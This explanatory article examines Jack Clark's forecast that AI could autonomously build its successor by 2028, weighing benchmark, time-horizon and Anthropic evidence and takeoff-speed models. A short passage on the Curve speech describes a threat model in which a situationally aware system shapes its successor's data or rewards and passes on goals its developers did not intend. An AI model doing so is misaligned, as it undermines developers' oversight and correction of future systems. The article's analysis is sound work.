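# Jack Clark on AI systems that speed up AI research and may build their own successors

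## What Clark means by AI that builds itself

Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, and the author of Import AI, a weekly newsletter about AI research. Since 2025 he has warned that AI systems are starting to contribute to their own development, and that one of them may fairly soon be able to develop its successor with no people involved. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an explainer from the education company DeepLearning.AI, traces the basic idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could redesign itself to be better and would soon far surpass people. Clark gives a date for when an AI system could develop its successor, and Anthropic is one of the companies that would build such a system.

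Clark started out as a technology journalist covering data centers. He recalls in *Import AI 431* (Clark, 2025) that he became "a worse journalist over time" because he spent his days printing out and reading AI papers. He left for OpenAI in 2016, soon after its founding, and co-founded Anthropic a few years later.

In October 2025, at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley, Clark said he could see a path to AI systems designing their successors. In May 2026 he estimated a roughly 60 percent chance that a system able to do so would exist by the end of 2028. In June he and Marina Favaro published a report on the subject for The Anthropic Institute. That month he also said in an interview for Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) that AI progress would speed up in the coming years. In October he told an IMF audience that the singularity had begun. He explains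 in *Import AI 480* that he means a period in which science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of the results.

Clark has a commercial stake in forecasting that AI will soon do the work of AI researchers, because that would make Anthropic's product worth a great deal. By June 2026 the company was valued at almost $1 trillion and was preparing to go public, according to Fortune (2026). *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who found in Anthropic's account some navel-gazing, "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs". That seems about right. The June report also urged an industrywide pause, which is harder to read as salesmanship, and Clark bases his May forecast mostly on public information, so outsiders can check it. He is also open about the conflict. Introducing the IMF speech, he called himself both a narrator of what is happening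 in AI and an agent behind it. In the speech he said that ever since he left journalism he had been trying to convince the world that AI might eventually build itself, so his belief predates most of the evidence he now gives for it.

### What there is to automate

A frontier model, meaning one about as capable as any in existence, starts as a neural network whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, software runs enormous amounts of text and code through the network and adjusts the parameters so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next. Further training follows, much of it on tasks where a program can grade the answer. For example, Beam, a model from the American startup Reflection, has 501 billion parameters and is somewhat less capable than frontier models. Clark reported that Reflection pretrained it for four weeks on 6,144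 Nvidia chips, using 23.8 trillion tokens (fragments of words or code). The company then spent four more weeks on about 10,500 chips rewarding the model for succeeding at coding and other tasks.

Most of the labor around a run like that is AI engineering. Engineers clean the data, write the training code, get thousands of chips to work together, launch the run, and diagnose crashes. Some of this work is very specialized. Kernel engineers, for instance, write the low-level code that maps an operation such as matrix multiplication onto a particular chip, and how well they do it determines how much useful computation a company gets for its money. Engineers can usually tell whether their work succeeded by checking whether the code runs or the training is faster.

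The rest is research judgment, which people in the field also call research taste. It means choosing which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and deciding which results to trust. Full-size runs are expensive, so researchers try ideas on small models first and then have to guess which gains will survive at a larger size. Once in a while this work produces an idea that changes the whole field. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, gives two examples: the transformer, which is the network design behind today's language models, and the mixture of experts, in which only part of the network works on any given token. (Beam uses 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters at a time.)

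But such ideas are rare, and Clark thinks ordinary progress comes from taking a system that works, scaling up some part of it, seeing what breaks, engineering a fix, and scaling it again. The boundary between research and engineering also moves. Picking which settings of a model to vary used to take a researcher's intuition, and software can now search over many of them. Whether AI can take over AI development therefore depends largely on how much of the work that seems to need a researcher's judgment can be done as engineering. In May Clark wrote that AI could already automate "vast swatches, perhaps the entirety, of AI engineering", and that nobody yet knew how much of the research it could do.

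### The stages in the Curve speech

At The Curve, Clark described in stages how useful AI had been for AI development. About four years earlier it had been useless, and about two years earlier it marginally sped up programmers. By October 2025 the field had reached what he called "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy and agency". As evidence, he said that coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write and run code with little supervision, were already speeding up developers at the AI companies, and that AI systems were contributing sizable chunks of code to the tools and training systems for later models. He said the next stage, self-improving AI, had not arrived, and asked where things would be in one or two years.

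If each stage lasts two years, self-improving AI would arrive around the end of 2027. That argument is weak on its own, since Clark drew the boundaries between stages himself and attached no measurements to them. The steps also differ in size, because AI only has to do more of the work to get from the second stage to the third, but has to do all of it to reach the fourth, including whatever turns out to be hardest.

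Clark also worried about growing signs of situational awareness in Anthropic's models, meaning that a model sometimes behaves as though it knows it is an AI system. He argued that a system that is increasingly self-aware and helps to design its successor will "surely eventually" be prone to thinking, independently of people, about how it might want to be designed. Two sentences later he made the much weaker claim that no system does this today, but he can't rule out that one will want to.

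The weaker claim is the one Clark can defend, and it doesn't require consciousness. He said in his preamble to the published speech that his view doesn't depend on whether the models are really self-aware. A system that filters the training data, or writes the tests that decide which behavior earns a reward, has some influence over what the next system becomes. If it has picked up a goal its developers didn't intend, it could pass that goal on. In May, Clark described a version of the problem that doesn't require the systems to want anything. He said that as AI systems contribute more of the research agenda for their own training, the methods could change so much that people no longer have good intuitions about them.

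### An event, a loop and a speed

Discussions of this subject run together three things that are worth keeping apart.

Automated AI research means that an AI system can do all the work of developing a successor without human involvement. Clark's forecast is about reaching this point.

Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, is a loop in which an AI system builds a better successor, which builds a better one in turn, and so on. Automating AI research in this way doesn't guarantee explosive progress, because the improvements may shrink with each generation. As an invented example, suppose each generation is 50 percent better at AI research than the one before. After ten generations, the system is about 58 times as good as the original. If the improvement instead halves each time, from 50 percent to 25, then 12.5, and so on, the system never gets past about 2.4 times the original, however long the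 loop runs.

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI capability rises once AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. Even in the first of those worlds, ten generations could take ten months or ten years. Progress could also speed up a good deal while people are still involved, so the question of speed arises before the event.

Anthropic's own usage blurs the first two. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Favaro and Clark use "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". That describes automated AI research and doesn't require a loop. They say that it has not happened yet and is not inevitable. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) uses the term more loosely, for AI that is merely "contributing to speeding up" AI research and development. By that definition, recursive self-improvement began some time ago, and a better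 compiler might also qualify. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, would rather not use the term for what is happening now. He expects models to become superhuman engineers of large computing clusters within a few years, and in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026) he calls the result "parallelized, AI-assisted language modeling".

### Clark's own wordings

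Clark has also described his forecast in several ways that aren't equivalent. In the central sentence of the May essay, he says he thinks that by the end of 2028 there will probably be a system powerful enough that it "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". This is a forecast about capability, so it could come true even if nobody has let the system try.

In the same essay, Clark also makes a nearer-term prediction that a model could train its successor from end to end within a year or two. He is confident of this only for a proof of concept below the frontier. He says frontier models may be harder because they cost much more and many people work extremely hard to make them.

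Axios reported the forecast as a better than 60 percent chance of an AI model "fully training its successor". This wording describes a model doing the work, whereas the forecast was about a model being able to do it. It also mentions only training, though developing a model includes deciding what to train. In a post on X, Clark used the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) to describe what he was forecasting. He used the abbreviation in the autumn, when he wrote that "full RSI" was now more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028.

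These could come true years apart. Suppose that in spring 2027 a university group leaves an AI agent alone with some chips, and the agent produces a small model slightly better than the one it runs on. That would be the proof of concept. By the following winter, a company's best internal model might pass every test of the whole job that the company can devise, while managers keep people in charge because they don't want to hand over a very expensive training run. "Could plausibly" would then be true, though outsiders might not be able to tell. The first frontier model that another model actually developed alone might arrive in 2029, after Clark's deadline. It would only become clear whether there is a loop a generation or two later, when the successors had either kept improving or stalled.

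Someone scoring the forecast at the end of 2028 could therefore call it right or wrong depending on which sentence they used. The May wording is easier to satisfy than one requiring that a model has actually built a frontier model, but it's harder to check because someone has to judge what a system could plausibly do.

"Training a model" is also ambiguous. In March, Clark (2026) wrote in *ImportAI 449* about language models that train other language models. He was describing PostTrainBench, a test in which a coding agent gets a small existing model and has to raise the model's score on a target benchmark. The agent does train a model, but people have already pretrained that model and set the goal, and the result is far weaker than the agent itself.

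### A hard case: Mirendil-Base

In autumn 2026 the startup Mirendil announced Mirendil-Base, a coding model that is about as good a test of these definitions as any so far. One researcher built it in three and a half months with less than $10 million of computing. Clark put the news under the heading "What RSI looks like" and estimated that a year earlier the same job would have taken a team of ten or more.

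The model has between 100 billion and 500 billion parameters. The researcher trained it only on public data, with code written from scratch on top of standard libraries. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026), it came second of five in the company's own test of how well models predict code, behind the Chinese model Kimi K3. The $10 million covers the AI agents' usage, the data processing and the preliminary experiments as well as the final run, which is often the only cost quoted.

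AI agents wrote more than 99 percent of the code, ran the experiments and diagnosed the failures, while the researcher chose which ideas to pursue and which results to trust. That is a large acceleration. Clark guesses that it cut the labor about tenfold, but no team of ten built the same model for comparison, and some of the saving presumably comes from a year of other people's published methods. The agents did nearly all of the AI engineering, but this isn't automated AI research, because their work depended on the researcher's choices.

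The second reason would hold even if the researcher had done no work during the three and a half months. A successor has to improve on the system that built it. Mirendil wrote that its next model "will be built partly by Mirendil models", which suggests that other companies' models did most of the work on this one, and the published results don't show that Mirendil-Base is better than those models. Mirendil says it has not reached fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, though it is closer than ever. The company has reason to sound close, because on November 12 it announced that it had raised $1 billion to automate AI research. Two of its founders came from Anthropic, where one of them had led an effort to do the same thing.

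Mirendil-Base also exposes a weakness in the stages from the Curve speech. The third stage included AI that contributed some of the code for its successors in October 2025, and a year later it still includes agents that write 99 percent of the code. The share of code can approach 100 percent without showing how far off the fourth stage is, because the remaining work is of a different kind. David Owen of the research group Epoch AI tried to test automation more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), and reports that the early answer is no. A more informative experiment for Mirendil would be to repeat the project without the researcher, with an AI system choosing the ideas and judging the results, and see whether the resulting model was better than the one that made it.

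## The forecast that AI could build its successor by the end of 2028

In *Import AI 455*, the May 2026 essay with his forecast, Clark argues that AI can already do nearly all AI engineering, that most progress in AI comes from engineering, and that AI systems can chain engineering tasks into longer and longer stretches of work. If all three claims are right, an AI system should soon be able to improve on itself at least somewhat. AI systems may still lack creativity. Clark thinks they might become inventive enough to replace human researchers, but that even uncreative models could improve themselves, only more slowly.

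Clark put the chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 at 60 percent. He also gave 30 percent for 2027, with some reluctance, and didn't expect it in 2026. That leaves 30 points for 2028, and the other 40 cover later dates and the possibility that it never happens. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2027, only 70 points remain, so the chance for 2028 becomes 0.30/0.70, or about 43 percent. Clark presents evidence that AI is getting better at AI development, then states his probabilities without deriving them. Someone who accepted all of the evidence could reasonably have put the chance by the end of 2028 at 40 or 80 percent.

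### What the benchmarks measure

Most of Clark's evidence comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a score. He relies heavily on these four:

| Benchmark | Task | Early top score | Top score in Clark's essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench | Fix a reported bug in a real open-source program | about 2% (late 2023) | 93.9% (2026) |
| CORE-Bench | Rerun a published paper's code and answer questions about the results | 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
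| MLE-Bench | Build machine-learning systems for 75 competitions from the website Kaggle | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |
| PostTrainBench | Train small existing models to do better on chosen tests | none given | 25–28% (April 2026), against 51% for human-trained versions |

SWE-Bench and CORE-Bench are saturated, meaning scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish one system from another. Of the four benchmarks, PostTrainBench is the closest to testing whether AI could build its successor, and AI did worst on it. The human score comes from the developers' own released versions of the same small models, so the agents were compared with skilled professionals. Clark says the agents achieved about half the human uplift, but their 25 to 28 percent is about half the humans' final score. If the models scored above zero before anyone worked on them, the agents' share of the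 improvement was smaller than that.

Clark knows that benchmarks have flaws, so he relies on the overall trend across many of them. Flaws that differ from test to test should roughly cancel out, but these tests share a big flaw, which is that somebody else chose the problem, prepared the materials and decided how to score the answer. Developers also train models on tasks like this using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), that method is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Rising scores across these benchmarks are therefore weaker evidence about research than they appear. Clark makes a similar point about kernels, where software can easily check the result, but he doesn't extend it to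 the rest of his list.

The objection is weaker for engineering, where answers can mostly be checked. Models are also improving on newer, harder tests. In ProgramBench, an agent gets a compiled program and its documentation and has to rebuild the program from scratch. Every model scored zero when the test came out in May 2026. By the autumn, Clark reported, Claude Opus 5.5 had fully rebuilt 18.5 percent of the 200 programs, and on 70.5 percent of them it passed more than 95 percent of the checks. His claim about engineering looks sound, except perhaps for the messier parts of the job that no benchmark covers.

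### Longer chains of work

Clark uses time horizons from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to show that AI can take on longer tasks. METR estimates how long skilled people take to do a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The horizon was about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024, 6 hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Clark points out that many tasks in AI research, such as cleaning data or launching an experiment, take a person only a few hours.

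A 12-hour horizon means that a model fails half the time on tasks of that length, so people can't leave it alone for 12 hours and trust the result, though Clark's essay sometimes reads as if they could. In a hypothetical project of ten such tasks, each depending on the one before, a model that never caught its own mistakes would succeed about once in a thousand tries (0.5 to the tenth power). Real agents catch some of their mistakes and try again, and in research many failed experiments are harmless. Anthropic also notes that the trend looks the same at an 80 percent success threshold.

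Clark cited Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, who thought it reasonable to expect a horizon of about 100 hours by the end of 2026. Getting there from 12 hours takes about three doublings. In June Anthropic put the doubling time at roughly four months, which would bring the horizon to 100 hours in early 2027, slightly later than Cotra suggested. It has become hard to check whether models are keeping to that schedule. According to the same report, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what its tasks could measure. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Their update added much longer tasks, and Newsroom America reported that some abilities were still rising exponentially.

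### How much of AI progress is engineering

Clark's argument depends most on the claim that AI advances mainly through engineering, which is also harder to test. He borrows Edison's remark that genius is 1 percent inspiration and 99 percent perspiration, but those percentages measure effort. If the inspiration determines what the other 99 percent of the effort is spent on, automating that 99 percent doesn't make an AI system able to invent.

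In June Favaro and Clark answered this objection in Anthropic's report. They repeated that field-changing ideas are rare, and argued that even if Claude never acquires good research taste, people who only set directions can steer far more work than before. That's true, but it describes faster research with people still involved, and the forecast is about research without them. They also suggested that models may learn taste the way they learned to explain why a joke is funny, after failing at it for a while.

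Some experiments from 2026 support the view that much progress can come from engineering. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) set agents to improve on the best published models for 20 scientific machine-learning benchmarks, and the agents succeeded on all 20. Claude Opus gained 10.4 percent on average, almost entirely through "a bag of ML-engineering tricks", so the published models had considerable room for improvement that needed no deep insight. Simple add-ons for generating ideas and managing experiments raised the gain to 20.1 percent. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) took computer science papers, deleted each paper's main contribution from its code, and had agents try to beat the original, giving them a score after each attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 58 percent of its runs.

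Agents did much worse when they had to match a specific new algorithm. Owen and Lynette Bye chose a recent training technique that the models had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. They then asked agents to discover something that worked as well. In October, the best attempts got 15 percent of the technique's gain, after using thousands of dollars' worth of computing on experiments. One technique is a small sample, but this tests what human AI researchers do much more directly than fixing bugs does.

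This may matter less for the forecast than it seems. A successor only has to be better than the system that built it, so if engineering tricks alone can achieve that at the frontier, automated AI research has arrived, even if the research isn't creative. Clark himself thinks it "safe to bet" that uncreative systems can push themselves forward. Yet he also gives the need for creativity as his reason for not expecting a self-built successor in 2027, which doesn't fit well with that bet. If engineering is enough, his 30 percent for 2027 looks low, but if a frontier model needs new insights, the engineering scores do much less to support his 60 percent for the end of 2028. Perhaps he isn't sure which is true, and his number averages over both.

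### Three tests of research at Anthropic

Anthropic asks each model it releases to make code that trains a small language model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about 3 times the starting speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times, and might get much further in a month. Anthropic cautions that the multiple depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. Anthropic presents the test as a small version of research, but it tests engineering because the goal and the correctness checks are fixed in advance.

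The company's experiment on AI supervision is closer to real research. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open safety problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score is the share of the gap a method closes between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If those were 60 and 80 percent, a method that got the strong model to 70 percent would close half the gap. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing.

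The result is impressive, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. So the experiment didn't show that the agents can guess which gains will hold at production scale, which is a large part of research judgment.

Anthropic also tried to measure judgment. It collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the person 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time. But Anthropic had picked these moments because the person's choice left room for improvement. On 127 other moments, where the person had chosen well, the models won only about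 20 percent of the time.

If a share *x* of a researcher's decisions are poor, the two rates together imply that the model wins 0.64*x* + 0.20(1 − *x*) of the time, which exceeds one half only when *x* is above 68 percent. Researchers at Anthropic presumably make poor decisions less often than that. The rise from 51 to 64 percent in about five months is more informative than the level, and it suggests that the models' judgment is improving along with their other abilities.

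### Creativity since May

In May, Clark admitted that the evidence for AI creativity was thin. Mathematicians had used a Gemini-based system on about 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős, and it had produced 13 solutions, one of which they thought was interesting. Clark also saw it as a mildly bad sign that Move 37, the famously unexpected move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, was still the most impressive example of AI creativity ten years later.

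In September OpenAI released an AI proof that settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize question about the equations of fluid flow. In *Import AI 480* Clark describes a system at the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, that proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture, open since 2008, concerns when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. The system had a complete proof on the third day, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. These results make it hard to argue that models can't come up with ideas. Clark's own worry in May that mathematics might be unusually suited to AI still applies. Checking a proof with Lean costs little, while a new idea for pretraining a frontier model can only really be tested in a large and expensive run.

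Clark gave the IMF an example from theoretical physics. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems in *TheoPhysEval*. A typical problem would take a world expert a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them at an average cost of under $3. Its score was lower at first, but rose when the experts rechecked their own solutions and found subtle errors. Clark told the audience that frontier science tests creativity, and that creativity in science should carry over to AI research.

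The physics result only weakly supports that. Chandra and colleagues call their problems "turn-the-crank" research, which takes expertise but little originality. In their experience, agents lack taste in problems and are poor at switching to a related, easier question when the original proves too hard. They say they can't quantify this, but *FrontierPhysics* (2026) comes fairly close. For that benchmark, 42 physicists turned their own research into 56 tasks in which an agent has to review the literature, plan and carry out the research, and write it up. No setup passed more than 46 of its 168 attempts, or 27 percent. The best agents fell short mainly in rigorous reasoning and expert intuition. The two benchmarks are graded differently, but the gap between 98 percent on calculations and 27 percent on whole projects is large for a single field.

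Clark has better evidence in TasteVal, a benchmark from P-Zero Research that he discusses in *Import AI 476*. It measures how well a model designs experiments and interprets the results on eight AI development tasks, such as choosing pretraining data. Claude Opus 5.5 beat a baseline from 24 experts by a factor of 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost per attempt. Scores had doubled every three months since December 2025. Clark moved his most likely year from 2028 to 2027 while discussing this result, though he gave no new percentages. P-Zero counts picking interesting problems as part of research taste, but TasteVal doesn't measure this because it fixes the problem in advance.

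Models do worse on tests that include it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals on which experienced researchers had strong views. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing and an estimated 77 percent for a human researcher. A model with better taste than the researchers would also score lower, but that probably isn't what happened here. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes another test, in which five models had 12 hours and powerful Nvidia chips for machine-learning research and had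 to develop their own experiments and measures of success. All five fell below the target.

AI systems became able to solve hard problems set by other people sooner than Clark expected, so he was right to bring his date forward. They are still worse at choosing which problems to work on, and this is now the best reason to doubt that an AI system will build its successor in 2027.

### Other forecasts, and what a miss would show

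In November, some outside forecasters also shortened their timelines in response to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concluded that full automation was nearer than he had thought but gave no date. He still finds it plausible that a shortage of computing power for experiments will become a bottleneck. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

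Others think the whole subject is overblown. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who wrote that the big AI companies were all jumping on the "hype train" of recursive self-improvement. Clark told Axios that he wanted to "tell the whole story", abundance as well as risk. That reply addresses his motives, but a forecast can be correct even if the company making it has a commercial reason to do so. Nathan Lambert's disagreement is more substantive, since he expects superhuman engineering without general superintelligence. But even if Lambert is right, Clark's forecast could come true if superhuman engineering is enough to build a better model.

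In May Clark also said that if automated AI research hadn't arrived by the end of 2028, he would conclude that the current paradigm had "some fundamental deficiency" that people would have to invent a way past. This is too strong. It would follow only if automated AI research were certain to arrive by then without such a deficiency. Suppose instead that it had an 80 percent chance of arriving on time without one. An overall forecast of 60 percent would then imply a 25 percent chance of a deficiency. After a miss, that chance would rise to 0.25/0.40, or about 63 percent. A miss would therefore be real evidence against the paradigm, but other explanations would still be plausible.

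Favaro and Clark gave some of those explanations themselves in Anthropic's report, a month after the essay. They wrote that progress might require more energy and computing than exist, and that chip production or the growth of electricity grids could be the real limit. They also expected that Anthropic would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Declining to let a capable model train its successor wouldn't make the forecast wrong, but an agreement to build such models more slowly, which is roughly what Clark asked for at the IMF, might well push the date past 2028.

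## How fast progress could become

AI is already speeding up work at Anthropic, according to the company's own figures. In Anthropic's June report, Favaro and Clark write that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

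The 80 percent figure looks fairly reliable, and may be slightly low because the system that credits lines of code to Claude misses some of them. Favaro and Clark acknowledge that the eightfold figure "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it counts lines of code rather than what the code achieves. They also use two baselines for it, 2024 in one place and 2021–2025 in another. These are not equivalent, because output per engineer was flat through 2024 and then climbed during 2025.

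In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, on projects they would have done anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Favaro and Clark expect the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

They also report that Claude succeeded on 76 percent of the most open-ended coding tasks in May, up from 26 percent six months earlier. A separate Claude graded these sessions, counting one as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. A lenient grader could inflate the success rates, but it would explain the rise only if it had become much more lenient over those six months. Changes in the tasks people gave Claude might explain some of the rise.

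### What controlled trials add

Developers can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers, who brought 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The developers took 19 percent longer with AI allowed, yet afterwards they believed that AI had cut their time by about 20 percent. They had overestimated the speedup by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19/0.80). If Anthropic's researchers overestimated by the same factor, their fourfold gain would be about 2.7-fold.

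The trial is only a rough guide, because the developers in it used much weaker models, and the bias may have changed too. When METR repeated the exercise with newer tools, the results pointed to a speed-up. But many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI, which made the sample unrepresentative and the estimate unreliable. METR's October assessment of Anthropic looked at the company directly, though outsiders can't see much of the evidence. An uplift of two to three times for Anthropic's research staff in March 2026 seems plausible, but nobody has measured it well.

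### Why more code is not equally faster research

Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times less common in Anthropic's API, the interface other companies' software uses to reach Claude. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, but the fixes, though useful, didn't bring the next model four years closer.

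Amdahl's law gives a more general reason. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, the speed-up of the whole is

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI makes 90 percent of the work 10 times faster, that part takes 9 percent of the original total time. The rest still takes 10 percent, so the whole job takes 19 percent as long, which makes it about 5.3 times faster. Even if AI did its 90 percent instantly, the whole job would be only 10 times faster.

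The formula can also be used to check the staff poll. Suppose AI made the tasks it helped with eight times faster, in line with the growth in code. To make a researcher four times as productive overall, it would have to help with about 86 percent of the job. That's a lot for a job that includes meetings, waiting for experiments and working out what the results mean.

Anthropic has already run into such a limit. As Claude produced more code, human review became a bottleneck. According to The Transcript Desk's *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*, Clark told the Odd Lots podcast in June that the extra code also broke the system engineers use to get changes into the codebase, and they had to stop and fix it.

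But AI can take over some of the bottlenecks too. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, so people still have to check the code. If AI's share of the work rises from 90 to 99 percent, the ceiling on the overall speed-up rises from 10 times to 100 times. The last few percent matter a lot for takeoff speed, and they probably include much of the research judgment that models are still weak at. Clark said on the podcast that Claude agents do effective safety research when a person gives each one a different area to pursue. Without that direction, they tend to produce formulaic work that doesn't advance the field.

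### Three futures

Favaro and Clark describe three ways AI progress could go. In the first, it levels off, either because current methods stop producing gains or because chips and electricity run short. Even then, they expect today's models would change the economy a great deal as more organizations adopted them. They think this future is unlikely because every capability they can measure has so far kept improving on trend. This isn't very strong evidence, since an S-curve looks much like an exponential until its growth starts to slow.

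In the second future, AI does most AI development, but people still set research directions and judge the results. Favaro and Clark think this is where things are probably heading. Each better model would help the staff build the next one, and a company of 100 people might do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Takeoff could be fast, but only as fast as people could make the remaining decisions. On Odd Lots, Clark said AI companies were already getting compounding returns from their own tools.

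The third future is full recursive self-improvement, with people mostly checking the work. The pace would then depend on how much computing power the systems had and how quickly they found ways to use it more efficiently. Favaro and Clark call this plausible but don't give a probability. Clark's 60 percent forecast suggests he thinks the second future is quite likely to be a short stage on the way to the third.

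Even in the third future, Favaro and Clark expect much of ordinary life to change more slowly than AI does. However much intelligence is available, it will still take decades to learn what a drug does over decades of use, and elections won't come any sooner.

### Whether software progress feeds on itself

A self-improvement loop can speed up or peter out. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined which was more likely, writing for Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. They asked what would happen if AI systems did all the research on AI software, meaning algorithms and training methods, while the supply of chips stayed the same. Better software would let the same chips do more research. Eth and Davidson concluded that progress accelerates only if better software adds research effort faster than new ideas get harder to find.

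As an invented example, suppose AI software takes six months to double in efficiency, and each doubling doubles the research effort. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the next takes 4.5 months and the one after that about 3.4. Progress keeps accelerating until something else limits it. If each doubling takes three times as much work, the next two take 9 and 13.5 months, so progress slows even though people aren't slowing it down.

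Eth and Davidson thought the history of AI algorithms made acceleration a serious possibility. In a follow-up model for Forethought, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated about a 60 percent chance that AI would compress more than three years of progress into a single year after full automation, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. These estimates depend on sparse data and a good deal of judgment.

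Technology in general has been much harder to keep improving. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate for the whole economy implying that each doubling of productivity takes about 8.6 times as much research as the one before. At that rate, a loop that only doubled research effort each time would slow down very quickly. Explosive progress requires AI software to be far easier to keep improving than most technology. It may well be, since the field is young and researchers can test many ideas in hours, but progress could get harder as they use up the easy improvements.

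The main objection to Forethought's analysis is that AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and adding researchers doesn't create more chips. If half of a project's time goes to running experiments, Amdahl's law implies that even infinitely fast thinking would only double the project's pace. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on staff and computing power from four AI companies to study whether more research labor could make up for a shortage of computing power. It largely could in one version of their analysis, but not in another that accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments.

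Davidson has replied that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, and that better researchers need fewer experiments. This helps with ideas that work the same way on small and large models, but much less with ideas that need a full-size run to be tested well. So fully automated research could be much faster than today's without setting off an explosion. How much faster depends partly on how many important ideas need full-size runs, which nobody seems to know.

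### How Clark's expectations have grown

Clark used to expect AI to have only a moderate effect on the economy. In March 2025, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen asked him how fast the United States would be growing in ten years. Clark gave 3 percent a year as his bear case and 5 percent as his bull case, compared with a recent average of about 2.2 percent. He expected AI to create a very fast-growing but small sector, while large sectors such as healthcare adopted it slowly. He also pointed out that AI developers kept running into thousands of small problems when they moved into the physical world, as they had with self-driving cars. Cowen expected less, about half a percentage point of extra growth a year. Clark admitted that he had consistently underestimated AI and might be doing so again.

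By May 2026 he was forecasting an economic boom without precedent. In a lecture at Oxford, which he published in *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026), he made these dated predictions:

| Date | Prediction |
|---|---|
| November 2026 | AI is good enough at biology to be highly relevant to science and potentially to bioweapons |
| April 2027 | People and an AI system together make a discovery that later wins a Nobel Prize |
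| November 2027 | Autonomous companies bring in tens of millions of dollars in revenue |
| April 2028 | Two-legged robots begin doing useful work alongside tradespeople |
| December 2028 | AI systems can design their own successors autonomously |

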